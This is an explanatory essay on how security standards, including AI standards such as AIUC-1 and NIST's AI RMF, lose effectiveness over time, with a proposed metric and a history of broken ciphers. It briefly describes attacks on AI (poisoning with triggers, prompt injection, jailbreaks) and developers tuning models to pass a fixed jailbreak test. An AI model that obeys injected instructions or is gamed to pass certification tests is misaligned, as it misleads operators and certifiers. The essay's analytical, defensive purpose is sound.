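# How long security standards stay effective as attack techniques change

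## Security standards and the attacks they are written against

A security standard is a published set of security requirements against which someone can check a system or an organisation. The requirements are based on attacks that are known or expected at the time of writing, so a company can meet every one of them and still be breached by an attack that appeared after publication. How soon that happens depends partly on what the standard requires and on which attacker it was designed to stop.

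*Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), a specification from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), covers household devices such as cameras, door locks and baby monitors. Its Provision 5.1-1 requires that once a device has left its factory state, any password on it must be unique to that device or chosen by the user. This addresses a weakness that manufacturers had created by selling many devices with the same login, such as "admin" for both name and password. In late 2016, malicious software called Mirai used known factory credentials to log in to devices over the internet and join them into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under common control, which flooded several prominent targets with traffic. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. *Understanding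 the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) traced its growth to a peak of 600,000.

A manufacturer could satisfy ETSI's provision 5.1-1 with passwords that simply count upwards from one device to the next, but an attacker would soon guess the pattern. The next provision addresses this by requiring manufacturers to generate passwords in a way that reduces the risk of automated attacks. Pandza (2021), the rapporteur of the European Standard that grew out of the specification, stated in a February 2021 presentation, *EN 303 645*, that the text covers every major large-scale attack on consumer devices "seen to date", and listed Mirai as an example.

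### Checking a product against a standard

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes the international definition of a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. According to a note to the definition, standards are presumed to be acknowledged rules of technology partly because their publishers amend them "as necessary to keep pace with the state of the art". In AI, the word also covers documents that a single company writes and maintains.

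A control is a safeguard that a standard requires or recommends, such as a unique password or a limit on login attempts. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The version that Pandza presented had 33 requirements and 35 recommendations. A manufacturer that leaves out a recommendation must record why.

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process, organisation or person meets specified requirements. Merkel (2021), in *Self Declaration and Attestation*, divides it into four questions: how the thing should perform, how anyone knows that it does, who vouches for it, and what assurance there will be later. Testing, inspection or an audit supplies the evidence. A manufacturer that vouches for its own product issues a supplier's declaration, while certification requires an independent body to vouch for it and issue a certificate. The last question concerns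 surveillance, in which assessors repeat some of the checks to keep the certificate valid.

Surveillance can establish that this year's cameras still have unique passwords, but not whether unique passwords still keep attackers out. Even a new standard can fail to address the danger. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element will not ensure electrical safety, however carefully a laboratory tests the cord.

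The threat model, a statement of the attacker's assumed goals, access and resources, determines which attacks matter for a security standard. NIST's glossary describes threat modeling as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and the defence of, for example, a host, a system or a piece of data. ETSI's specification is meant to protect against elementary attacks on fundamental design weaknesses. It does not focus on attacks that are prolonged or sophisticated, or that need sustained physical access to the device. Taking a camera apart on a workbench to extract its secrets therefore does not show that the standard failed at its purpose. The range of attacks that count as elementary can grow even if the text stays the same, because an attack that takes an expert a month today may be available as a ready-made tool in a few years.

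### Prescriptive, process and outcome requirements

A prescriptive requirement specifies the means of protection. For example, a rule may require a device to encrypt its traffic with keys of at least 128 bits. An assessor can check this quickly, and two assessors should agree. Carnahan and Phelps give an example from plumbing, a standard that requires water pipes to be copper of a given gauge and diameter. A manufacturer following that standard cannot switch to stainless steel, however well steel would perform.

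A process requirement specifies an activity, such as carrying out a risk assessment. ETSI requires manufacturers to publish a policy for people who report security flaws, with contact details and timelines, and recommends that they do their own threat modelling. Such requirements do not determine which flaws a manufacturer will find, so a company can comply either by thoroughly analysing recent attacks or by hastily filling in a form.

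An outcome requirement specifies the result and lets the implementer choose how to achieve it. For the water pipe, it would state the pressure that the pipe must withstand and how to test it. For a security product, it would ideally state the strength of the attacker that the product must withstand. ETSI's provision 5.1-5 comes close to this by requiring a device to have a mechanism that makes brute-force attacks over a network (trying passwords until one works) "impracticable", unless the device's limited resources rule that out. The manufacturer may cap the number of attempts, lengthen the wait between them or find another way. But the provision doesn't specify how much time or computing power the attacker has, so somebody has to choose those figures before a test can be very useful.

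*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is a report on insurance for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. Central to the report is the distinction between having a safeguard and having one that works. The report compares this to the difference between asking whether a car has brakes and asking whether it can stop within a certain distance. For an agent, asking how many jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) succeed in a standard set of tests is a stronger question than asking whether it has any safeguard against them.

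Carnahan and Phelps favour performance-based standards where possible because they think standards should not impede innovation. ETSI calls its provisions primarily outcome-focused, and Pandza gave future-proofing as one of the reasons. One drawback, which ETSI acknowledges, is that some ways of meeting its requirements make compliance very difficult, or even impossible, to demonstrate under certain testing regimes. Not every provision is purely outcome-focused. The rule on default passwords leaves some choice of method but prescribes a property that the passwords must have.

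AI standards show the same mixture. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for the way an organisation manages its AI systems. AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, covers companies' use of AI agents. Trout and colleagues compare the three by how much technical detail they prescribe and whether they set a level of performance. In terms of the three kinds of requirement, their comparison comes out roughly like this:

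| Document | Main kind of requirement | Performance testing | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Process | Required, no pass mark | Yes |
| NIST AI RMF | Process, with suggested technical controls | Recommended, no pass mark | No |
| AIUC-1 | Prescriptive and outcome | Required, with pass marks | Yes |

The report's example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false statements. AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards, including filters that check whether sources support an answer, and certification requires passing third-party tests. A supplement to NIST's framework names hallucination and recommends ways to measure and reduce it. ISO/IEC 42001 never mentions it, and the nearest control directs organisations to define and document how they verify and validate their systems. Three of the report's authors, including the lead author, work for the company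 that owns AIUC-1. They disclose this and list the drawbacks of their standard, which they call rigid, burdensome and "something of a moving target".

That last complaint follows from a choice that Trout and colleagues think everyone writing an AI standard faces. Standard writers can set specific requirements and revise them as fast as the technology changes, as AIUC-1's owner tries to do every quarter, or they can refer to "best practices" and give users and auditors little guidance. Abstract wording may well stay in force longer, but the protection does not necessarily last longer.

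### How catalogues describe attacks

To tell whether a standard still addresses current attacks, an evaluator needs a list of those attacks at a consistent level of detail. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines the four levels usually used. A tactic is the attacker's reason for an action, and a technique is how the attacker achieves that goal. A sub-technique describes the same behaviour more specifically, and a procedure is the particular implementation an attacker used.

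Mirai's tactic was to gain initial access to a device. The technique was using valid accounts, the sub-technique was using default accounts, and the procedure was how Mirai used its own set of logins. How long a requirement stays useful depends a good deal on which of these levels it addresses. If ETSI had banned only the logins Mirai tried, an attacker could have got round the rule with a new list. Provision 5.1-1 addresses the sub-technique because it rules out all shared default passwords.

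MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that runs federally funded research centres, maintains the best-known technique catalogue, ATT&CK. MITRE started it in 2013 to support a research project on detecting intruders inside company networks and released it publicly in 2015. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, explain how its editors build an entry. Each technique has a name, a numerical identifier, and tags for the tactics it serves and the platforms it affects, such as Windows or Android. A description covers what attackers use it for and how it varies. Other fields cover how defenders might detect it and any mitigations that could prevent it. The editors record documented uses by named groups or software under "procedure examples". Most of the information comes from public threat intelligence and incident reports, so an attack that nobody reports publicly is unlikely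 to get an entry. The editors also draw on published research into new techniques, if these closely resemble what attackers commonly do.

ATLAS is MITRE's counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* gives a count of 101 techniques for August 2026. ATLAS borrows ATT&CK's structure of tactics and techniques and links them to case studies. One case study describes an attack on a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority, with losses of over $77 million. MITRE (2023) bases the catalogue on observed attacks and also on "realistic demonstrations" by AI red teams, groups that attack a system to test it. A technique's inclusion in ATLAS is therefore not proof that criminals or spies are using it.

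### The main attacks on machine learning

Machine-learning systems are vulnerable to ordinary intrusion and to attacks that exploit how a model learns from data or responds to inputs. Most discussion covers five classes of attack.

- Evasion: the attacker alters an input so that a finished model misreads it, as when small changes to an image make a classifier give the wrong label.
- Poisoning: the attacker tampers with the training data or with the model itself, so that the model performs badly or misbehaves when a chosen trigger appears.
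- Model extraction: the attacker questions a model repeatedly and uses the answers to copy it or to recover some of its internal values.
- Privacy attacks: the attacker uses a model to learn about the data behind it, for instance whether one person's medical record was in the training set.
- Prompt injection: the attacker puts instructions into text that a language model will read, either directly or through a document or web page, and the model follows them against its operator's wishes.

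Specialists classify attacks on AI differently, so the number they count depends partly on what they treat as a single attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of the field, sorts attacks by the type of AI system and then by the attacker's objective. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, sorts them by technical method into eleven types. When the guide compares its list with NIST's, data poisoning corresponds to five NIST entries and prompt injection to six. It lists no counterpart in either NIST's taxonomy or ATLAS for adversarial fine-tuning, in which an attacker uses further training to make a model misbehave.

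### Matching duties to attacks

Comparing a standard with a catalogue is harder than comparing two catalogues, because a catalogue lists attacks and a standard lists requirements. The catalogue entry "default accounts" and the requirement "passwords shall be unique per device" concern the same problem, but only a person who understands both can tell. To work out how much of a catalogue a standard addresses, someone has to map each requirement to the techniques it would hinder and decide how much hindrance is enough to count.

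Even the password rule is hard to map. ATT&CK's entry for valid accounts also covers accounts other than default ones, and a unique password doesn't stop an attacker who has stolen it. An evaluator who works with sub-techniques can credit provision 5.1-1 with the one for default accounts. An evaluator who works only with techniques has to credit it with the whole entry, which is too much, or with none of it, which is too little. Process requirements are harder still to map. A required risk assessment might lead a company to defend against any technique in the catalogue, or against none, so its place in the mapping is almost arbitrary. Any such comparison therefore puts ISO/IEC 42001 at a disadvantage and favours a detailed document like AIUC-1, regardless of which prevents more attacks.

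Strom and colleagues warn against treating ATT&CK as a checklist, because attackers keep changing their procedures and defenders cannot know all of them in advance. Some entries describe actions that administrators perform every day, such as looking up a computer's network settings. A defender who records each use of one command for doing this may consider the technique covered, although an attacker can get the same information by other means. Organisations also differ over whether a technique counts as covered once they collect data on it, once they raise an alert, or only once they can stop it. Strom and colleagues do not choose one definition, but they ask that anyone who maps defences to ATT&CK be able to explain which procedures those defences cover.

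## What it means for a standard to lose effectiveness

Mapping a standard to a catalogue tells an evaluator which attacks the standard addresses, but not how many it prevents. To find that out, the evaluator has to compare systems that comply with similar systems that don't. The effectiveness of a standard at time t is then:

E(t) = 1 − (success rate of attacks on compliant systems ÷ success rate of attacks on comparable non-compliant systems)

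E is 1 if no attack on a compliant system succeeds, 0 if compliance makes no difference, and negative if compliant systems do worse than the others. Medical researchers calculate vaccine efficacy the same way, by comparing infection rates in people who did and did not receive the vaccine.

In a hypothetical example, during the first year after a password standard for home cameras comes out, attackers take over 200 of 10,000 compliant cameras and 2,000 of 10,000 similar cameras that still have shared default passwords. The success rates are 2% and 20%, so the standard's effectiveness is E = 1 − 0.02/0.20 = 0.90. In the fifth year, attackers take over 800 of the compliant cameras and 2,000 of the others. The rates are now 8% and 20%, so E has fallen to 0.60. A fall like this is decay if the text of the standard and the way manufacturers implement it have stayed the same.

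A rise in break-ins does not by itself show decay. If attackers became twice as successful against both groups, the rates would rise to 4% and 40%, but E would still be 0.90. E can also drop while compliant cameras remain as safe as before. If attackers lost interest in default passwords and the rate for non-compliant cameras fell from 20% to 10%, E would fall from 0.90 to 0.80. It therefore helps to publish both success rates along with E.

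The "comparable" requirement in the definition is hard to meet. Companies that comply may also have larger security teams, and once nearly everyone complies, there are few systems left to compare them with. A laboratory can avoid these problems by building the same product with and without the required controls and attacking both versions. It then has to set the attacker's budget, because a control that raises the cost of a break-in from $100 to $10,000 stops an attacker with $1,000 but not one with $20,000.

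### Useful life

The useful life of a standard is the time from publication until E(t) falls below a threshold that the evaluator stated in advance. If the cameras' protection declined steadily between the two measurements, the password standard's useful life ended in the third year with a threshold of 0.75, but had not ended by the fifth with a threshold of 0.50. Anyone who chooses the threshold after seeing the figures can therefore make the same standard look durable or obsolete. Two measurements are too few to show whether the decline was steady, let alone to estimate a half-life or hazard rate.

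A standard that starts below the threshold has a useful life of zero, even if its effectiveness never falls. People often confuse four things with decay: a gap present at publication, poor implementation, a change in the protected system, and attackers moving to targets the standard doesn't cover. Rewriting the standard may fix a gap, but it won't do much about poor implementation, such as a company ignoring the standard between audits.

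### Gaps present at publication

In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues looked for weaknesses in three American standards by assuming perfect compliance and considering what could still go wrong. Internal Revenue Service (IRS) Publication 1075 protects federal tax information, PCI DSS protects payment card data, and NERC CIP 007-6 covers computer systems that help run the electric grid.

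Six researchers read Publication 1075 line by line, each working alone, and logged every provision that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. They then compared notes and kept only the findings they all accepted. Smaller groups audited the grid and card standards. The researchers measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that allows for agreement by chance. Alpha was 0.815 for Publication 1075, 0.801 for the grid standard and 0.797 for the card standard, and researchers usually treat anything above 0.8 as high.

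The audits produced 148 concerns: 81 in Publication 1075, 46 in PCI DSS and 21 in the grid standard. The researchers rated 28 of them high or extremely high risk, based on how likely and severe the consequences would be. Publication 1075, for instance, let technicians restore a system from a backup without checking whether an attacker had already infected the backup. Stevens and colleagues judged the grid standard the strongest of the three, but it is also by far the shortest. It has 79 controls, compared with 309 in Publication 1075, and the two have almost the same number of concerns per control.

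Four compliance experts then assessed 49 of the concerns. They confirmed 36 from experience, called 10 plausible and rejected three. The sample favoured serious concerns, so these proportions may not hold for all 148. The expert on the grid standard confirmed only one of nine, and pointed out that other standards in the same family help protect the same systems. Someone who audits one standard alone can therefore report a gap that another standard closes.

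*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to AI. It selected three of the 16 documents reviewed in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C²AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023): NIST's AI RMF; the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), by an expert group of the European Commission; and the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator.

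Five researchers audited the documents line by line in a study that ran from May 2023 to May 2024. Their agreement was 0.88 for the NIST framework, 0.84 for the ICO toolkit and 0.90 for ALTAI. Four experts then checked a subset of the findings, prioritizing the serious ones, and a finding was kept only if three of them supported it. The audit identified 136 concerns in total. For example, the ICO toolkit suggests mapping how data flows through a system but does not require it, and the NIST framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them.

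High agreement means the researchers saw the same problems in the text, not that attackers would exploit them. Some of the incidents that Madhavan and colleagues use as examples involved no attacker, such as the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car and the algorithm that predicted British exam grades in 2020. Closing those gaps might do a lot of good without changing E(t). Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that ALTAI and the ICO toolkit were never meant as strict security standards, but audited them because organisations use them that way.

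### What the audit's four metrics measure

Madhavan and colleagues give each concern a risk score, its probability (1 to 5) multiplied by its severity (1 to 4). They also assign it one of four root causes from the earlier study: an under-defined process, an ambiguous specification, a data vulnerability or an unenforceable control. From these they calculate four metrics.

| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
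| Risk Severity Index (RSI) | Sum of all risk scores ÷ number of concerns |
| Root Cause Vulnerability Score (RCVS), one for each cause | Sum of risk scores for that cause ÷ sum of all risk scores |
| Attack Vector Potential Index (AVPI) | Sum over all causes of (share of concerns with that cause × its RCVS) |
| Compliance-Security Gap Percentage (CSGP) | Concerns rated high or extremely high risk ÷ number of concerns × 100 |

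The RSI is an average of expert ratings, with a maximum of 20. It was 10.54 for the NIST framework, 10.10 for the ICO toolkit and 9.21 for ALTAI.

The next two metrics measure less than their names suggest. A document's RCVS values always add up to 1, so the average the paper reports is just 1 divided by the number of causes. It is 0.25 for the NIST and ICO documents, which have four causes, and 0.33 for ALTAI, which has three. The AVPI mostly measures how far the concerns cluster under one cause. ALTAI's 28 concerns split into 19, 5 and 4 among its three causes, and the squares of each cause's share of the total add up to 0.51, the AVPI in the paper. The same calculation gives the paper's other two values, 0.29 for NIST and 0.30 for ICO. A document with a single trivial concern would get an AVPI of 1, the worst possible.

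The paper presents the CSGP as the percentage of high-risk concerns that a framework leaves unresolved. But the formula counts every high-risk concern as unresolved and divides by the total number of concerns, so it gives only the share of concerns that the auditors rated high-risk. The CSGP can therefore rise when a standard improves. For example, a standard with 20 concerns, 12 of them high-risk, has a CSGP of 60%. If its publisher fixes the other eight, the CSGP rises to 100%.

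The headline percentages also disagree with the paper's own counts:

| Framework | Concerns | High or extremely high risk | Share from the counts | Headline CSGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.23% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75.00% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80.00% |

The mismatch appears in both the first version of *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, from February 2025, and the July 2025 revision. In both, the table of risk levels swaps the NIST and ALTAI rows, and the discussion gives a third CSGP value for NIST, 56.41%. The paper has two sets of rules for rating a concern, a risk matrix and a list of numerical thresholds, which might explain some of these discrepancies. They affect the comparison because the headline figures put the ICO toolkit well behind the NIST framework, while the counts put all three documents within three percentage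 points of one another.

Even a corrected CSGP would not measure a rate of decay, because the formula does not include time, attack success rate or a comparison with organisations that ignore the framework. The researchers audited each text only once. In the workshop slides *Security-First AI Governance*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) describe the results as "design-stage risks, not deployment audits" and leave a study over time to future work.

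The ages of the three documents also cannot substitute for repeated audits. The latest dates that Xia and colleagues list are July 2020 for ALTAI and May 2022 for the ICO toolkit, and NIST published version 1.0 of its framework in January 2023. The documents differ in purpose and length as well as age. The two older ones appear to have aged worse in the headline figures, but this pattern largely disappears when the shares are calculated from the counts.

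A second audit of the same text some years later would be more informative, though not conclusive. The new auditors would know about attacks that were unknown to the first team, and would probably notice flaws that the first team had missed. Only the concerns based on new attacks would point to decay, and somebody would still have to show that more concerns on paper mean more successful attacks. *A Novel Model for Vulnerability Analysis through Enhanced Directed Graphs* (2021) raises this problem for security metrics in general, citing earlier reviews which found that hardly any metrics have solid theory or evidence behind the correlation claimed for them.

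### Poor implementation, changed systems and displaced attackers

In September 2013, auditors certified that the retailer Target complied with PCI DSS. Two months later it suffered a large data breach. Stevens and colleagues cite the case as evidence that compliant organisations can still lose data. They also report that many organisations do their compliance work just before an audit and then neglect it. One card-industry assessor told them that companies typically assign one or two people to this work full-time for the last 30 to 40 days before an inspection. A breach at a certified company could therefore mean that the standard failed or that the company had stopped following it. To measure how much a standard has lost effectiveness, an evaluator has to count a system as compliant only if it met the requirements when the attack happened, regardless of its certification.

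Organisations can also do more than a standard requires. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) describes how providers of essential services add their own measures to fill real or perceived gaps in mandatory programmes. These measures make attacks on compliant systems less likely to succeed. An evaluator who doesn't allow for them will credit the standard with protection it didn't require, and may not notice for years that the standard has become less effective.

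A standard can also lose effectiveness because the system it protects changes. In the audit of Publication 1075, seven concerns involved cloud storage and five involved portable devices such as phones and laptops. A tax agency that moves its records from its own servers to a cloud provider changes what the standard must protect. If the old servers would have resisted today's attacks as well as they resisted earlier ones, the agency's loss of protection comes from the move rather than from new attack techniques.

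Judging whether a standard has lost effectiveness gets harder when a whole industry changes. A standard that claims to cover current systems has lost effectiveness if it protects only a kind of system that hardly anyone still runs. It is probably best to report two values of E, one for systems like those in use when the standard was published and one for systems in use now. The first isolates the effect of improved attacks, while the second is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the standard.

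Attackers who switch targets can make a standard look better than it is. Under the grid standards, the largest power producers must apply every control and smaller ones only some. The expert who reviewed that audit believed that attackers could use public information to find the facilities with fewer obligations and exploit the missing controls. In the camera example, if attackers shift some of their effort from compliant cameras to the rest of the market, the takeover rate might fall from 2% to 1% for compliant cameras and rise from 20% to 25% for the others. E would then rise from 0.90 to 0.96, even though total takeovers across the two groups would increase from 2,200 to 2,600. In such a case, E partly measures the movement of attackers to other targets.

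### Hard cases

One PCI DSS rule restricts the use of CGI scripts, an old way for web servers to run programs, to access cardholder data. Stevens and colleagues thought the rule sound but too narrow, because many other kinds of application can now reach the same data. Suppose 80% of attacks once went through such scripts and the rule stopped 90% of those, or 72% of all attacks. If only 10% of attacks now take that route, the rule prevents 9% of all attacks, even though it still stops 90% of those it addresses.

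The rule is still as effective against attacks on scripts, but it has lost nearly all its value against theft of card data. Companies adopt the standard to prevent that theft, so the rule's useful life should depend on how well it does so. Dropping the rule could still be a mistake. Attackers may have abandoned this route because almost everyone has closed it, in which case they could return to it. If they still use it against non-compliant systems, the rule still provides some protection.

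It is also hard to say whether a standard has lost effectiveness when a flaw existed at publication but nobody knew about it. *Evolve or Die*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, describes software companies that had hired security testers and fixed everything the testers found. Several years later, customers began reporting vulnerabilities in code that the companies hadn't touched. The post argues that the code had in effect worn out like a machine, because methods of finding flaws had improved while the companies' defences had stayed the same. A commenter, Ryan Russell, objected that the vulnerabilities had been there all along.

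Both are partly right. The flaw is old, but attackers succeed more often only when they learn to find it, so by the definition of E(t) this is decay. If a competent reviewer could have spotted the flaw at the start, it was also a gap, and a better first edition would have avoided the loss. Another commenter, Dan Weber, imagined a program that is safe until the maintainers of a software library it relies on change how the library works. The program's own code stays the same there too, but a change in the system around it created the weakness.

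Publication 1075 also required users to change their passwords at fixed intervals. Stevens and colleagues call this requirement obsolete because research has shown that it encourages people to write new passwords down near their desks. They argue that it pushed organisations into a worse decision than they might have made without it, which would give this control a negative E. It is not clear that the control decayed, though, because people probably wrote their passwords down from the beginning and only the evidence changed.

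The rule belongs to a part of Publication 1075 that accounts for about half the concerns in the document. That part was copied from older versions of NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which NIST has since updated twice. An evaluator should date copied provisions like these from the original text, because reissuing them under a new date doesn't update their content.

### Why effectiveness falls

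A new component can expose a product to attacks that there was no reason to consider when the standard was written. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists several subjects that standards need to address as AI systems act more independently, including limits on what an agent may execute and how agents communicate with one another. The controls in a standard for text-only chatbots, for example, might limit the harm from prompt injection to an occasional embarrassing answer. If operators then let the same model send email and make payments, a successful injection can cost money, and any message the model reads could contain one. A standard can lose effectiveness abruptly in this way, because one software update may add the component to every copy of a product.

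A standard can also lose effectiveness more slowly, as developers tune their products to its published test. Suppose certification requires a model to resist 95% of a fixed list of 500 jailbreaks. A developer can train the model to refuse those 500 and pass easily, while an attacker who words the request differently succeeds as often as before. The developer has implemented the standard fully, but passing the test is no longer good evidence of resistance to other attacks. Evaluators can check for tuning by trying the same new attacks on products certified in different years. Tuning is a likely explanation if the newer products do worse, but if all the products do equally badly, the attacks have probably improved.

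An audit can distort behaviour in other ways. Stevens and colleagues found that companies using automated monitoring faced additional PCI DSS checks on it. A company worried about failing those checks could avoid them by not using automated monitoring.

A known attack can also get cheaper. Suppose a standard requires a secret code with a trillion possible values, an attacker with $1,000 can try a billion of them, and attacks on systems without a code always succeed. The attacker's chance of success is 0.1%, so E is 0.999. If the cost of guessing halves every two years, the same $1,000 buys 32 billion guesses after ten years, and E is still 0.97. E falls to 0.49 after 18 years and to zero after 20, so almost all of the loss comes in the second ten years. Someone who extrapolated the first ten years in a straight line would expect E to stay above 0.5 for more than another century.

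Finally, an assumption behind a requirement may turn out to be false. The grid standard let operators keep a manufacturer's default passwords if documents showed that the manufacturer had generated them pseudorandomly, with a different one for each device. That is safe as long as nobody can predict the passwords. The auditors worried that a manufacturer might derive them from something like a serial number. An attacker who worked out the method could then get into all of that manufacturer's devices, but not those of other manufacturers. Encryption standards rest on a much broader assumption, that nobody will find a mathematical shortcut for breaking the cipher, and a single discovery can weaken every system that uses it.

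## How long cryptographic standards have lasted

Cryptography has the longest record of security standards with known dates of publication and failure. Researchers attack these standards in public, and anyone can check a claimed success, for instance by testing whether a recovered key works. Five well-known standards have failed:

- DES, the Data Encryption Standard, was the US government's cipher for unclassified data. Its 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values.
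- MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Digital signatures are safe only if nobody can produce a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint.
- WEP was the original encryption for Wi-Fi networks.
- TLS 1.0 was an early version of the protocol that protects connections between browsers and websites.

| Standard | Published | First serious weakness | Practical break | Formal withdrawal |
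|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977 | 1992 | 1997 | 2005 |
| MD5 | 1992 | 1996 | 2004 | 2011, for signatures |
| SHA-1 | 1995 | 2005 | 2017 | 2013 for new signatures, 2030 for all uses |
| WEP | 1997 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
| TLS 1.0 | 1999 | 2002 | 2011 | 2021 |

A serious weakness here means a published flaw or attack that makes a standard weaker than its designers intended, even if nobody could exploit it yet. A practical break is the first public demonstration of an attack on the full standard. Some of the dates are debatable. For example, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman argued in 1977 that a $20 million machine could search every DES key in about a day, so one could date the first serious weakness in DES to that year, the same year the standard was published.

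The following intervals are differences between calendar years, so they can be off by a year. Those for SHA-1 use the 2030 withdrawal date.

| Standard | Publication to break | First weakness to break | Break to withdrawal | Still in use after the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 20 years | 5 years | 8 years | At least 28 years |
| MD5 | 12 years | 8 years | 7 years | At least 20 years |
| SHA-1 | 22 years | 12 years | 13 years | 9 years so far |
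| WEP | 4 years | 1 year | 3 years | At least 9 years |
| TLS 1.0 | 12 years | 9 years | 10 years | At least 9 years |

The standards in the table were broken a median of 12 years after publication, with a range of 4 to 22 years. The table leaves out standards that have survived, such as AES, the cipher that replaced DES. AES was published in 2001 and still has no practical break. Excluding survivors makes standards look shorter-lived than they are, but survival analysis can correct for this.

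All five standards stayed in use for at least nine years after somebody had broken them. Microsoft did not remove DES from the Windows login system until 2025. In 2012 investigators found that the Flame spyware had used an MD5 collision to pass itself off as Microsoft software, and in 2024 researchers used MD5's weakness to attack a protocol that many companies still use for network logins. The card industry's PCI DSS allowed WEP until mid-2010, although thieves had got into the retailer TJX through a shop's WEP network in 2005 and gone on to steal more than 45 million card numbers. The 2020 Brexit deal still required SHA-1 and 1024-bit RSA for messages containing DNA profiles, which Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, attributed to unthinking cut-and-paste.

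SHA-1 is the only case in which the withdrawal came before the break. NIST stopped approving it for new signatures at the end of 2013, about three years before anyone produced a collision. NIST could act early because the 2005 attack had shown years earlier that SHA-1 was weak.

### Gradual failure

DES failed mainly because computing got cheaper. A 1992 attack by Eli Biham and Adi Shamir needed fewer steps than trying every key, but the attacker first had to get the victim to encrypt about 2^47 chosen messages, so trying every key turned out to be easier. In 1997, volunteers who pooled thousands of computers over the internet found a DES key in about three months. A year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found one in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

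It is possible to forecast this kind of failure. Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul (2001), in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, published a method for calculating how long a key must be to give adequate protection until a chosen year. Its default assumptions are:

- Starting point: DES gave adequate commercial protection in 1982, when breaking it would have taken about 500,000 MIPS-years. One MIPS-year is a year's work for a computer that executes a million instructions per second.
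- Computing power: the same money buys twice as much every 18 months.
- Budgets: attackers' budgets double every ten years.
- Cryptanalytic progress: better methods halve the work of breaking RSA every 18 months, while methods of attacking a sound cipher do not improve.

The amount of work that an attack must require in year y is then:

W(y) = 500,000 × 2^((y − 1982) × (12/18 + 1/10)) MIPS-years

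For a cipher that attackers can break only by trying every key, each extra bit doubles the work. The required key length therefore grows by about 0.77 bits a year, from 56 bits in 1982 to 93 bits in 2030. At that rate, a 128-bit key remains adequate until 2075.

RSA, a system for encryption and digital signatures, needs much longer keys. Its public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who can factor that product can work out the private key. For the best published factoring method on ordinary computers, the work for a number N grows roughly in proportion to:

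exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

In August 1999, researchers factored a 512-bit number with around 10,000 MIPS-years of work. According to the formula, a 1024-bit number takes about 7.5 million times as much, or 75 billion MIPS-years. Three years of the assumed progress in factoring would cut this to a quarter by 2002, or about 19 billion, just below that year's requirement of about 21 billion. For 2001, the figure is 30 billion against a requirement of 12 billion, so on the default assumptions, 2001 was the last year in which a 1024-bit key gave adequate protection.

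For longer keys, the result depends heavily on the assumed rate of cryptanalytic progress. The same calculation for 2048-bit RSA gives:

| Better methods halve the work | Last adequate year for 2048-bit RSA |
|---|---|
| Every 18 months (default) | 2022 |
| Every 36 months | 2030 |
| Never | 2043 |

These dates mark when a key starts to offer less protection than DES did in 1982, not when somebody will break it. Nobody publicly broke DES until 15 years later. With the same gap, the first public factoring of a 1024-bit RSA key would have come around 2017, but it still hasn't happened. The estimates have therefore been conservative so far, probably because factoring methods improved more slowly than expected. An intelligence agency could have factored a key of that size in secret.

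Other forecasts were also too early. Campus Technology's *Researchers Step Closer to Cracking RSA Encryption* (2007) described 1024-bit keys as the next hurdle after researchers factored a 307-digit number of a special form. Progress on ordinary RSA numbers was slower. In 2020 a team factored RSA-250, an 829-bit number, using 2,700 core-years of computing (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher raised the record to 896 bits in September 2026, using the company's AI model Claude and idle graphics chips. By the formula above, a 1024-bit number is still about 30 times as hard to factor as an 896-bit one.

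Nadia Heninger, a member of the team that factored RSA-250, told SciTechDaily that researchers need to set such records regularly to keep recommended key sizes up to date.

### Sudden failure

Lenstra and Verheul's method can't account for unforeseen attacks, such as the one that broke SIKE, a scheme that let two computers agree on a secret key. SIKE's basic design dates from 2011, and its developers entered it in NIST's post-quantum competition in 2017. NIST wanted algorithms that could withstand quantum computers, which could factor large numbers quickly if engineers managed to build big enough ones.

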